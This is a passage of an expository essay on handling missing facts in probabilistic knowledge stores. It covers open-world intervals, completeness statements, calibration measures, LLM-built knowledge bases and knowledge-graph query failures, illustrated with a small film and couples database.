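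The Thornton calculation also shows why the method is fast. All four films are interchangeable for this pair, so the program can compute 0.91 once and raise it to the fourth power. Grouping unlisted facts avoids writing them out, and safe queries still take time proportional to the number of listed rows. Questions with "not" are harder because raising the probability of a missing fact may lower the probability of the answer, so the program has to work out which facts to set to 0 and which to λ. Ceylan and colleagues construct a question that is easy in a closed world but NP-complete in an open one.

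The upper end is only as reliable as the choice of λ. Lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the upper end for Thornton and Aniston from 0.09 to 0.004. One natural choice for λ is the threshold below which an extraction program discards facts, since any fact it discarded must have scored lower. But this doesn't cover facts the program never scored. The Smiths are presumably Will Smith and Jada Pinkett Smith, who both acted in *Ali* and married in 1997. If the program never processed a page about their wedding, an upper limit of 0.3 on the relationship has no basis, and here it makes a true claim look improbable.

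### When the interval is too wide

Four films are very few. Suppose the database also recognises 100 other films but has no credits for any of them. Each is another chance for a pair to have worked together:

| Are they a couple who shared a film? | Closed world | Open world, 4 films | Open world, 104 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt and Jolie | 0.28 | [0.28, 0.49] | [0.28, 0.80] |
| W. Smith and J. Smith | 0 | [0, 0.21] | [0, 0.30] |
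| Thornton and Aniston | 0 | [0, 0.09] | [0, 0.30] |

With 104 films, any two people have almost certainly shared one at the upper end of the interval. The upper end therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of the relationship, which is λ for both unlisted pairs. The interval for Thornton and Aniston carries hardly any information, and the evidence that set the Smiths apart no longer makes a difference.

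Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019), in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, report that upper ends computed this way tend to be very close to 1 in practice. This happens because the calculation gives every missing fact probability λ at once. With a table of scientists, for example, it treats everyone not listed as a scientist with probability λ, although fewer than 1% of people are scientists.

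Their remedy is to cap the average probability in a table. In the film database, the probabilities of the listed credits add up to 5.1, the expected number of true ones. If we know that the table should contain at most 9.9 true credits on average, that leaves 4.8 for missing credits, enough for 16 at 0.3 each. The completion most favourable to Thornton and Aniston puts both in the same eight films, so the upper end is 0.3 × (1 − 0.91⁸) = 0.16 instead of 0.30.

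The upper end of the probability can stay high even with caps. Friedman and Van den Broeck asked whether any scientist lives in Springfield, using a database of 500 people in which nobody is listed as both a scientist and a resident. Without caps, the upper end was 1 − 10⁻¹⁹¹. Capping scientists at 5% and residents at 0.5% reduced it to 0.96. If the same totals were spread evenly and independently over the 500 people, the probability would be only about 0.12. The upper end is so much higher because it covers the case in which the few residents are also the likely scientists.

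Caps also make the upper end harder to compute, because the program must choose which missing facts to raise. Friedman and Van den Broeck prove that this makes even some safe queries NP-hard. Their greedy method repeatedly adds whichever fact raises the query's probability most. For safe queries that use each table once, with a cap on one table, the method covers at least 63% of the distance from the closed-world probability to the true upper end. If the closed-world probability is 0 and the method returns 0.50, the true upper end is therefore between 0.50 and 0.79. A system should show 0.79, because 0.50 may be too low.

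### Things nobody has named

An open-world database still works from a fixed list of people and films, so it allows for a missing credit in a known film but not for a missing film. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (Grohe and Lindner, 2019) removes this limit. Its example is a database of temperature readings from two offices. If one office has always been at least 0.1 °C cooler than the other, a closed-world database gives probability zero both to its being 0.05 °C cooler tomorrow and to its being 10 °C warmer. Any sensible model should give the 0.05 °C difference a higher probability.

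A single λ does not work for an infinite list. Grohe and Lindner prove that independent facts can have given probabilities if and only if those probabilities have a finite sum. This sum is the expected number of true facts. If it were infinite, infinitely many facts would be true with probability 1, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma. But each possible world is a database with finitely many rows, so infinitely many films cannot each have a probability of 0.3.

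The limits can instead shrink along the list. Suppose a person's credit in the first unlisted film has a limit of 0.3, in the next 0.15, then 0.075, and so on, so that the limits for each person add up to 0.6. If all films are unlisted for Thornton and Aniston, the upper end of their interval is about 0.035 and stays there however long the list becomes. A program can approximate the exact answer by ignoring everything after the point where the remaining probabilities are negligible. However, somebody now has to justify the order of the list, because a film in twentieth place has a limit of less than one in a million.

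### Lists that are complete

All these methods limit how much might be missing. A more direct approach is to record where nothing is missing.

Under a strict open-world assumption, a store of positive facts can never justify a "no". Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this with a small store about Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown", as it would for any country the store doesn't list. A query for physicists who never won a Nobel Prize would return an empty list in the open-world system.

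A completeness statement is a claim that, for a particular set of facts, such as everyone Marie Curie advised, the store returns the same set as an ideal store containing every true fact. The example store lists eight people she advised. Given the completeness statement, anyone not listed was not her student. Elsewhere in the store, a missing fact may still be true.

Suppose that the cast lists of all four films in the database are complete, so that every true credit is listed, and that there are no other films. Thornton and Aniston then cannot have shared a film, so their interval shrinks to [0, 0], which is now justified. For Pitt and Jolie, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.28. The Smiths can have shared only *Ali*, which gives [0, 0.16]. Any width that remains is now due to a particular missing fact, which for the Smiths is whether they are a couple.

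A related kind of statement gives the number of entries a complete list would have. If Marie Curie received 37 awards and the store lists two, it has 5.4% of them. A reader then knows that 35 are missing, though not which ones. Sometimes the number follows from the meaning of the relation. Everyone has exactly one place of birth, so one entry is enough.

People can write such statements by hand, as contributors to Wikipedia and the film site IMDb do for some lists, but large stores need estimates. One method borrows from ecology, where biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond from how often they catch the same ones again. When many volunteers edit a store, each edit counts as a catch. If D is the number of items in the store, n the number of different items in a sample of edits, and f₁ the number of those that turned up only once, then the estimated true total is

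D / (1 − f₁/n).

If the store has 80 films and 10 films turn up only once in a sample of 50, the estimated total is 80 / 0.8 = 100, so about 20 films are missing. On Wikidata, estimators of this kind converged on the true number for five of the eight classes tested. Such estimates could also supply the totals that Friedman and Van den Broeck's caps require.

Other methods predict whether the list for a particular person is complete, using clues such as how well known the person is and whether the list has stopped growing. Razniewski and colleagues report scores of 90 to 100% on a combined measure of precision and recall for nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was marriage, where it remains hard to predict whether someone has had more spouses than the store lists. Completeness is therefore especially hard to certify for the couple table. For vague relations, completeness may not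 even make sense. Albert Einstein played the violin, but nobody can say whether a full list of his hobbies should include going for walks.

### Empty fields and certain answers

Many databases mark a gap with a null, a special entry for a field that has no value. Nulls make gaps easy to find but do not explain them. If the couple table had a row for Kunis with a null for her partner, the null could mean that she has a partner whose name is unknown, that she has no partner, or that nobody filled in the field. *Time to Move on* (2026) cites a survey in which database practitioners reported 23 uses of nulls, including marking dirty data and withholding confidential data. To show why a value is missing, a store has to record the reason separately.

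Whether a null matters also depends on the query. In an example from *Query-driven Data Completeness Management (PhD Thesis)* (2014), a table of students is missing the name of one student's school. A list of schools drawn from the table is incomplete, but a query that doesn't need the missing name can still return everything it should.

Adopting the open-world assumption can also erase recorded knowledge. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes how records about biodiversity research were converted into a knowledge graph. The original form let researchers enter "none" when a publication had not investigated any species or other taxon. In the graph, "none" became a missing arrow, which under the open-world assumption means that the publication might have investigated some. The developers ran out of time to fix this. A completeness statement or an explicit negative fact would have preserved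 the answer.

Without probabilities, the usual way to query incomplete data is to ask for certain answers. *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 16151)* (2017) defines these as answers that hold in every complete database compatible with the incomplete one. A possible answer holds in at least one of these databases. In an open world, it is possible but not certain that the Smiths are a couple. Certain answers are usually quick to compute for questions built with "and", but more complicated questions soon become intractable, and no algorithm exists for some of them.

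They are also of little use for many numerical questions. If one of ten salaries is missing, no average is certain, and the possible averages span a huge range. A common alternative is to fill the gap with an estimate, but *Querying Incomplete Numerical Data* (2022) warns that users then no longer know that anything was missing and may trust the result too much.

### Whether models respect the rule

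A correct completeness statement has no effect if the language model doesn't use it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models use such statements. In one case, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but does not mention approval. The model has to determine whether the service may go live. The correct answer is "unknown" if the record is open and "false" if it is complete. In a third version, the record is declared complete only for certain kinds of facts. The prompt always states which rule applies, and everything else stays the same.

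In 192 of the 320 cases, the correct answer depends on the rule. Of the six models tested, Llama 4 Maverick did best, getting 99% of these cases right in all three versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 77%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 18%. The results show that the task is solvable and that many models in use may still fail it, but the models came from only three developers and included none of the leading closed models.

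The most common mistake was excessive caution. When the third version described the relevant list as complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "false" in only 62% of cases. Most of its errors were to treat the answer as unknown, although it made no mistakes when the list was open. DeepSeek V4 Flash made the opposite error when the evidence came from one complete source and one partial source, treating absence from the partial source as proof of falsehood in 30% of the relevant cases. A system with a knowledge store could avoid both errors. Belardinelli and colleagues compute the correct answers with a short program, and a store could run the same kind of check and pass the result to the model.

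### Even odds and no evidence

People often write 0.5 both when the evidence is evenly balanced and when they have none. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and another has never been tossed. A cautious person might give either coin a 0.5 probability of heads. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, a standard method that starts with no preference among the possible biases changes the estimate much more for the untested coin, to 0.67, than for the tested one, to 0.5005.

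Open-world databases keep part of this distinction. Pitt's credit for *Mr and Mrs Smith* is in the table with probability 0.5, so its interval is [0.5, 0.5]. An unlisted credit has the interval [0, 0.3], and the width shows that the store has no entry for it. Only more information can narrow this interval, unlike the ranges in the previous section, which came from stopping a calculation early and would narrow with more computing.

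However, a listed 0.5 has the same interval whether it comes from two conflicting web pages or two hundred. To distinguish these cases, the store would need a range for listed facts as well, or at least a count of the sources. The interval [0, 0.3] for a missing fact is narrower than [0, 1], which would represent complete ignorance, because it assumes that a fact with a higher probability would be in the store.

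### Four kinds of answer

For a reader, the reason for a gap may matter more than its width. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, distinguish four relations between a claim and the available evidence. The film database can illustrate them:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | There is sufficiently reliable evidence for the claim | W. Smith acted in *Ali* |
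| Contradicted | There is reliable evidence against it | Pitt and Jolie are a couple now, if a reliable source pairs him with Aniston and the table allows one partner each |
| Unsupported | There is neither | The Smiths are a couple |
| Out of schema | The store has no way to express the claim | The Smiths met at an audition |

Each status calls for a different response. More searching might settle an unsupported claim, but settling where the Smiths met requires a new kind of table, because no number of new rows in the present tables would do it. If a system answers "no" in all of the last three cases, the reader can't tell which response is needed.

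The labels describe the evidence for a claim, so a supported claim can still be false if the store contains an error. The labels also require a threshold. W. Smith's credit at 0.9 presumably counts as supported, but whoever runs the store must decide whether Pitt's at 0.5 does.

### Two worlds that look the same

Li and Song prove that a filter relying on the store alone cannot let through every true claim and block every false one when the store has no evidence either way.

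Imagine two worlds. In one, the Smiths are a couple, but the couple table has no row for them. In the other, they are not a couple, and the table again has no row. All the other rows are the same, so both worlds produce the same store, R. The claim c, that the Smiths are a couple, is unsupported and not contradicted. A filter is a rule h that takes the question q, the store R and the claim c, and returns either "keep" or "reject". Because q, R and c are the same in both worlds, h(q, R, c) must also be the same. If it is "keep", the filter lets through a false claim in the second world. If it is "reject", the filter blocks a true one in the first. It therefore cannot do both of the following:

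- keep every true claim that is missing from the store;
- reject every false claim that the store does not support.

Choosing at random does not help. A filter that keeps the claim with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so the filter is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

The proof shows that neither a better search of the same store nor a better way of comparing its entries can help, because the store lacks the information that separates the two worlds. Li and Song use the example of Lou Seal, the mascot of the San Francisco Giants, and the question of when his team last won the World Series. If the store connects the mascot to the team but lacks the championship, a strict filter rejects the correct answer, 2014. Such rejections are more likely when an answer depends on a long chain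 of facts. If an answer needs three facts, each present in 90% of cases independently of the others, and there is no other route to it, a strict filter can keep the correct answer at most 73% of the time.

This result holds only if both worlds produce the same store. If the couple table is certified complete, the stores differ, because in the first world the table would have to list the Smiths. Rejecting unlisted claims is then justified. Retrieving more sources can also distinguish the two worlds, but only if a new source would differ between them. A marriage register might differ, but another page copied from the old source would not.

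The proof also assumes that the filter has only two outputs. A system that can answer "unsupported" may give that answer in both worlds. The answer does not settle whether the Smiths are a couple, but it correctly describes the system's evidence in both cases, and the system can decline to answer or search for more evidence.

Another option is soft weighting, which makes unsupported answers less likely without deleting them. The language model starts with a probability for each candidate answer, and the system multiplies it by

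e^(−strength × penalty),

then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to an answer that the store does not support and 0.2 to one that it does. With a strength of 2, a penalty of 1 for missing support and none for the supported answer, the unsupported answer falls to 0.35 and the other rises to 0.65. A strict filter would have reduced the unsupported answer to zero. Li and Song recommend a larger penalty for contradicted answers than for unsupported ones.

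Soft weighting doesn't distinguish the two worlds either, and gives the same 0.35 in both. Unlike a strict filter, though, it allows later evidence to restore the answer. An infinite penalty would remove that advantage by setting the answer's weight to zero, which no later evidence could change, just as a Bayesian learner can't revise a probability of zero. Li and Song suggest penalising missing support more heavily where the store is known to cover a subject well, and only lightly elsewhere. They report no experiments, and a store's operators would have to measure the right penalty for it.

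## Where the store's probabilities come from

So far, every calculation has taken the numbers in the film database as given. Now suppose a store contains the row "Pitt, married to, Aniston" with probability 0.7, and that software took it from a magazine page printed in 2003. The 0.7 could answer any of three questions, which have very different answers here:

| Question | Probability | What would settle it |
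|---|---|---|
| Did the software read the page correctly? | 0.7, as the sentence was convoluted | Someone rereading the page |
| Is the page right? | Close to 1, as they married in 2000 | A second, independent source |
| Are they married now? | 0, as they divorced in 2005 | A newer source |

Software can be perfectly calibrated on the first question, whether the page makes a statement, but misleading on the third, whether the statement still holds. Of 100 statements it marks 0.7, 70 may be on the page. If a third of those are out of date, only about 47 still hold. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which question it applies to, and so doesn't know what to check.

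### Facts that software reads from text

The large uncertain stores of the 2010s, including the academic systems NELL and DeepDive and Google's Knowledge Vault, got their probabilities from software that extracts facts from text. Ceylan and colleagues describe how such systems pass text through a series of statistical programs. Early programs label each word's part of speech, later ones decide which relation connects two names, and the output is a fact with a probability. This extraction confidence mostly concerns the first question in the table, because a program can correctly extract a claim that is false.

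Raw scores from such programs need adjusting before they can serve as probabilities. Knowledge Vault used Platt scaling, according to Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020), in *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction*. The method takes a score z and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)),

where a and b are the two numbers that best fit a set of examples whose truth is known.

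Most of these probabilities never reached a user, because the systems discarded every fact below a threshold. Some discarding is unavoidable, but it makes everything left in the store look almost certain. In what was left of NELL, 99% of the entries had a probability above 0.91. Ceylan and colleagues also looked at PaleoDeepDive, a DeepDive store about fossils, which had a much wider range of probabilities because its developers had supplied the data before discarding anything.

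Discarding uncertain readings also loses evidence that could have been combined. Suppose two independent pages each support a film credit with probability 0.7, and the credit is true if either is right. Together they give a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. A program that drops each reading as it arrives, because 0.7 is below the threshold, never combines them. The store then has no row for the credit, and a reader can't distinguish it from a credit that no page mentions.

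*TRIAGE* (2026) points out that if a graph arrives without its source text, its provenance or the extraction program's own probabilities, measures of how well the software extracted the facts are undefined. One can still ask whether the graph looks complete.

### Measuring calibration

To test a store's probabilities, someone has to find out which of a sample of its facts are true. The tester then sorts the facts into bins by stated probability and compares each bin's average probability with its share of true facts. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. For a calibrated store, all the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

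ECE = ∑ (facts in bin / all facts) × |share true − average probability|.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one. At a stated probability of 0.9, a true fact adds 0.01 to the sum and a false one adds 0.81. Lower is better for both measures.

Take twenty film credits, ten from studio cast lists and ten from fan forums. Nine of the studio credits are true, but only three of the forum credits. Three stores give them different probabilities:

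| Store | Studio credits | Forum credits | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.235 |

Store B is perfectly calibrated, since 12 of the 20 credits are true, but its probabilities don't show that the forum credits are less reliable. Store C is overconfident about both groups, but it ranks them correctly and has a slightly better Brier score than B. So a store can have an ECE of zero without showing a reader which credits are more doubtful.

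A store with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still have large errors for particular kinds of facts. For example, a store might assign a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 facts, 900 about famous people and 100 about obscure people. If 855 of the facts about famous people and 45 of those about obscure people are true, then 900 of the 1,000 are true and the ECE is zero. But only 45% of the facts about obscure people are true, half the rate the store assigns. Anyone who tests a random sample will mostly draw facts about famous people and may never notice the error.

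Tests show that this worry is realistic for any store that takes its probabilities from a language model. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. On the rarest diseases, the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports on models that recommend products from Amazon's catalogue. Between the most and the least popular items, the share of recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28% for a Mistral model and from 50% to 40% for a Claude model, but the models' average stated confidence barely changed.

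The remedy is to test rare entities separately, which takes a larger sample and someone willing to research obscure people.

### Scores for facts that no page states

Link prediction, another source of probabilities, uses the facts already in a graph to estimate which others are likely. Most link prediction programs are embedding models, which represent each person, film and relation as a vector. In a simple one called TransE, the vector for Jolie plus the vector for "acted in" should be close to the vector for a film she acted in. A possible fact scores higher when this distance is smaller.

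Developers usually train these models to rank candidates, and good ranking doesn't require sensible probabilities. Safavi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives 0.91 to Beyoncé being a citizen of India, 0.04 to the United States and 0.02 to jazz music. It does well on ranking tests because the right answer comes second. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) confirmed that popular models were uncalibrated and showed that Platt scaling and similar methods help. Scores for different relations may also be on different scales. In an example from *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), the best candidate for one relation scores 1.2 and the best for another scores 8.9, so if a program combines these scores, the result partly reflects the difference in scale.

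Whether rescaling works depends heavily on the test. Safavi and colleagues first followed the usual practice of treating every unlisted fact as false. After rescaling, the ECE of four models on a graph of encyclopaedic facts was between 0.018 and 0.031. The researchers then tested the predictions that someone filling gaps would use, those missing from the graph to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.8. Crowd workers checked 1,152 of these against Wikidata and Wikipedia. Only 55% were true, and the ECE was 0.296.

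Much of the difference arises because the second test leaves out every prediction that the graph already confirms. Its questions may also have no right answer. The rescaling had also used statements missing from the graph as examples of falsehoods, though some were true. The error wasn't reliably lower for common relations. It was below 4% for the countries where a language is spoken, but above 10% for which place contains another, a relation that appears 15 times as often in the graph.

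The models in that study are old. Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, address the underlying confusion directly by giving each candidate fact two probabilities: p, that it is true, and ρ, that the graph would record it if it were. When the graph has no such fact, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | not recorded) = p(1 − ρ) / (1 − pρ).

Suppose a film credit has p = 0.7. For a famous film, whose credits almost always get recorded, ρ might be 0.9, and a missing row lowers the probability to 0.19. For an obscure film with ρ = 0.2, a missing row lowers the probability only to 0.65, so it is much weaker evidence that the credit is false. The graph alone isn't enough to estimate both p and ρ, because a fact may be missing either because it is improbable or because nobody recorded it. Shihab and colleagues therefore estimate ρ from the relation and from how many facts the graph has about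 each entity, and warn that this estimate is only a rough proxy.

On a standard benchmark, their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.018, compared with 0.082 for an older model with rescaled scores. The error doubled to 0.036 when the false candidates were near misses that a model had scored as plausible, so they claim calibration only for the kinds of candidates they tested.

They also had three language models judge unrecorded candidates from five graphs against fixed excerpts of text. Among the candidates that their method ranked highly and an older one did not, the judges agreed on a confident verdict in 555 cases. Only 24% of those candidates were true, compared with 5% of random candidates of the right type. Such predictions are therefore worth looking up, but too unreliable to add to the store unchecked.

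### Language models that score facts

A language model can supply the probabilities too. Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, do this for questions with several conditions, such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". Their system works in five steps:

1. A search program fetches 20 candidates from Wikipedia.
2. A language model splits the question into atomic predicates, simple statements that are true or false of each candidate, and writes down how they combine: museum AND (Paris OR Amsterdam) AND NOT art.
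3. For each candidate and predicate, a language model gets a prompt asking whether the statement is true or false. The system doesn't let it write an answer. It reads off the model's internal scores for the next word being "True" or "False", z_T and z_F.
4. ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language described earlier, combines the results.
5. The system ranks the candidates by the combined probability.

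The probability of a predicate is

e^(z_T) / (e^(z_T) + e^(z_F)),

so a score for "True" that is 0.85 higher than the score for "False" gives 0.7. Suppose a science museum in Amsterdam gets 0.95 for being a museum, 0.02 for Paris, 0.9 for Amsterdam and 0.1 for art. The probability that it fits the question is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.77. A person can check that calculation and see which condition lowered the result most.

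The inputs are harder to check. The formula splits all the probability between "True" and "False", so a 0.5 can again mean either conflicting evidence or none. Errors in the inputs also compound. If a model gives 0.9 to three independent conditions that should each get 0.7, ProbLog returns 0.73 instead of 0.34 for the probability that all three hold.

Hoveyda and colleagues tested the system on 1,727 questions. They compared it with the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, deciding for itself whether each candidate fits. With the better of two search programs, the top-ranked candidate was correct this often:

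| Information given to the model | Model decides alone | OrLog |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the candidate only | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| Name and Wikipedia description | 26.3% | 30.8% |

The search program's own ranking achieved 18.2%, and for 43% of the questions none of its 20 candidates was correct. With descriptions, OrLog gained most on questions with "or", a word the model tended to treat as "and" when deciding alone. Without descriptions, OrLog did worse than not reranking at all, which Hoveyda and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated scores.

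A larger model didn't always help. With descriptions, Qwen 2.5 did as well with 7 billion parameters as with 72 billion (30.3% and 30.0%), while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 16.0%. These models are now old, and newer ones may produce better scores. The experiment measured rankings, which can be right even if every probability is too high, so showing a reader 0.77 would require a separate test of whether 77% of such candidates fit. The difference descriptions made suggests that the model's score is most useful as a judgement about a text it is given. The store can then keep that text beside the score as its source.

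### Language models that write the store

Some projects go further and have the model write the facts. To build GPTKB, researchers ask a model for everything it can state about one person, then about each person, place or thing in the answer, and so on. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examines a version with 100 million facts. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a successor with 38.4 million facts, which cost about $7,000 to build and was made with more care to separate things that share a name. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopaedia written in a similar way. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) describes small Prolog fact files that models wrote on 25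 famous topics, such as Plato and the French Revolution.

| Store | Model | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 94.5% |
| LLMpedia | GPT-5 mini | 68.4% |
| Prolog files | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.2% |
| Prolog files | GPT-4.1 | 99.6% |

GPT-4.1 appears twice, at 75% and 99.6%, so the figures depend on more than the model. Famous topics are easier, and the Prolog files contain many easy statements, such as that one concept is "related to" another. The checking also differed, with people checking the Prolog files and another language model judging GPTKB v1.5 from snippets of web pages. In LLMpedia, only 1.2% of the claims were false, but the checkers could neither confirm nor refute another 30.5%.

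Obscurity doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. As the GPTKB v1.5 crawl moved outwards, fewer of its subjects appeared in Wikidata, but Ghosh and colleagues found no drop in accuracy. This doesn't contradict the results on rare diseases, because GPTKB contains only what the model generated without being asked for specific facts, while a test can ask about things the model would have left out. In GPTKB 2.0, people could verify 96% of all sampled entities and 90.5% of those missing from Wikidata.

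The 94.5% comes from 200 facts that people checked, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The rows of GPTKB 2.0 have no probabilities. Giving each row a probability of 0.945 would make the store well calibrated overall, but as with store B above, nobody could tell which two million rows to doubt. The rows have no source pages either, so the simplest check on an extracted fact, rereading the page, is impossible.

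Such a store can easily contain errors about time. GPTKB v1.5 lists William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of a congressional district in Ohio. He did serve in Congress, but for a different district. The store is also incomplete in ways that matter for a table of couples. Only 16% of its marriages appear in both directions, so a search from one partner may find a marriage that a search from the other misses. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing reverse entries, it gave the right name in only 9% of cases.

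*GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that builds such stores from any model, includes false statements so that people can inspect what a model represents as true. This use is legitimate and makes the model's own ignorance visible, but anyone who wants to treat the same rows as facts about the world must compare them with outside evidence.

Even that comparison can mislead. Garrido-Merchán and Puente automatically checked 76 of their facts against Wikidata, and only 47% passed. Of the 26 that the program marked as contradicted, 24 were matching errors. For instance, it matched *Hamlet* to the 1948 film instead of the play. Calibrating the store with those results would have made its probabilities far too low.

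### Should a parts list have probabilities?

Suchanek and Luu, in *Knowledge Bases and Language Models*, extend the point about aeroplane screws and object to probabilities for any definite list. They argue that because a modern aeroplane has millions of parts, thousands could be missing even if each part in a company's database had a probability of 99%.

Even if all of this is true of screws, a company may still want probabilities to express doubt about its records rather than about the parts. Someone may have mistyped a part number, or a mechanic may have replaced a screw without updating the database. A probability of 0.99 means that about one such record in a hundred is wrong. In a database of a million such records, that is about 10,000 errors. Deleting the column of probabilities would leave those errors in place, and the company would lose its means of telling doubtful records from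 sound ones.

The reply doesn't apply to lists that create facts rather than report them, though. If the manufacturer's design document defines which screws belong to an aircraft model, then a screw on the list belongs, and 0.99 would be a mistake. A list of what mechanics installed in a particular aircraft is a report, and can be wrong. A probabilistic database can hold both kinds of list, with a probability of 1 for every row of the design list, but somebody has to decide which kind each table is.

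Suchanek and Luu also argued more specifically against replacing the database with a language model, and this argument is stronger. Training a model on a correct parts list adds doubt, since the model may forget some parts and invent others. A probability column adds no errors to the list itself, though at worst its probabilities are wrong. For a safety-critical part, even a good probability is only a reason to inspect some records before others.

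### When predictions fill the gaps

In *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, Soru (2026) proposes combining all these sources. Soru criticizes extraction software for computing probabilities and then discarding them at the first step, so they never reach the program that has to act on them. In the proposed system, small language models would extract facts from the web and keep their own confidence as the starting probability. The system would merge reports of the same fact across documents and languages, then use similar facts to estimate probabilities for those that no document supports.

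For example, nobody may have published the probability that a person aged 20 to 22 has visited Ibiza. If the store contains a probability of 0.33 for ages 18 to 20, and data on how visits to similar destinations vary with age, it can estimate the missing figure. The estimate is useful, but it fills a gap that readers could previously see, so a search for age groups without data no longer finds this one.

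To keep recorded and inferred values distinguishable, the store must keep the source of each number. Soru's diagram marks predicted cells with a dashed border, and Soru asks for a web standard that would attach provenance and calibration method to each probability. But the proposal's sample entry, about someone liking Ferraris, contains only the fact and the number 0.3, so a reader can't tell whether the number came from a survey or was guessed from neighbouring cells.

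Corrections can make a probability's origin even harder to trace. Suppose an image program assigns a probability of 0.9 to an object being a cup and 0.6 to its being a container. Since every cup is a container, the second number can't be lower than the first, so Soru's system would adjust them to be consistent. The smallest adjustment, measured by squared distance, makes both 0.75. No source produced that number, and the correction doesn't show which of the originals was wrong.

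The store can also base predictions on earlier predictions. If it uses its Ibiza estimate for ages 20 to 22 to fill in ages 22 to 24, then uses that result to fill in the next group, a whole column may rest on a single survey. Soru's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how accurate such chains would be. Safavi and colleagues' 55% is a reason to be cautious and to test inferred values separately from recorded ones.

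One safeguard is to leave the recorded cell empty and put the prediction in a separate column, along with the method and rows used to produce it. A reader could then see both the estimate and the gap, and if the survey turned out to be wrong, software could find every number that depended on it.

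## Turning a question into the right query

A store can hold the right fact, with a sound probability and a source, and still return nothing if software fails to turn a person's question into the right lookup. Researchers call this task knowledge-graph question answering. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" Answering it takes two steps through the graph, one from the film to its director, Christopher Nolan, and another from Nolan to University College London (UCL).

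### From words to a lookup

The software first has to identify which entity the question names. An entity is any person, film or other thing with its own node. *Inception* is both a 2010 film and a 1962 album by the jazz pianist McCoy Tyner, and a large graph may have a node for each. If the software picks the album, it looks for the album's director and returns nothing.

Next, the software chooses the relations, whose labels rarely match the words of the question. Here "director" has to become "directed by" and "study" has to become "educated at". The graph may also have a relation called "field of study". If the software picks that one and the store has no entry for Nolan under it, the query returns nothing, even though the store records his university. The software must also follow each relation in the right direction. "Directed by" runs from a film to a person, so following it backwards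 from *Inception* means searching for films directed by *Inception* instead of the person who directed it.

The software can then write a formal query:

```
SELECT ?school WHERE {
  inception_film  directed_by  ?person .
  ?person         educated_at  ?school .
}
```

The names with question marks are unknowns for the database to fill in. It searches the whole store and returns every school that fits both lines. Anyone can read the query and see what the software looked for, but a query with a single wrong name or arrow can return no results.

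Alternatively, a language model can follow paths through the graph. In Think-on-Graph, a widely used method from 2024, the software lists the relations attached to *Inception*, the model picks the promising ones, and the software fetches the entities at the other end. These steps repeat until the model judges that it has enough to answer. This method handles loose wording better because the model chooses from the graph's own labels. However, it keeps only a few options at each step, so if it keeps the film's studio and drops Nolan, it can't reach UCL.

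As a shortcut, many systems fetch a subgraph, a small part of the graph around the named entity, and give it to the model all at once. The model then has no access to facts outside the subgraph.

### Five reasons for an empty result

| Cause | Example | Is the fact stored? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The software picks the jazz album | Yes | Pick another node |
| Wrong relation | It looks up "field of study" | Yes | Pick another relation |
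| Fact not retrieved | The subgraph includes Nolan but not his university | Yes | Search more widely |
| Fact not stored | The store has no row for Nolan's education | No | Find a source and add the row |
| Question outside the schema | "Which tutor encouraged him?", in a graph with no relation for tutors | No | Add a new relation |

Only the last two are gaps in the store, and they match the statuses "unsupported" and "out of schema" from the earlier discussion of missing facts. If a system reports all five as "no information found", the other three, which are search failures, also look like missing knowledge. A reader might waste time looking for a source for a fact the store already has.

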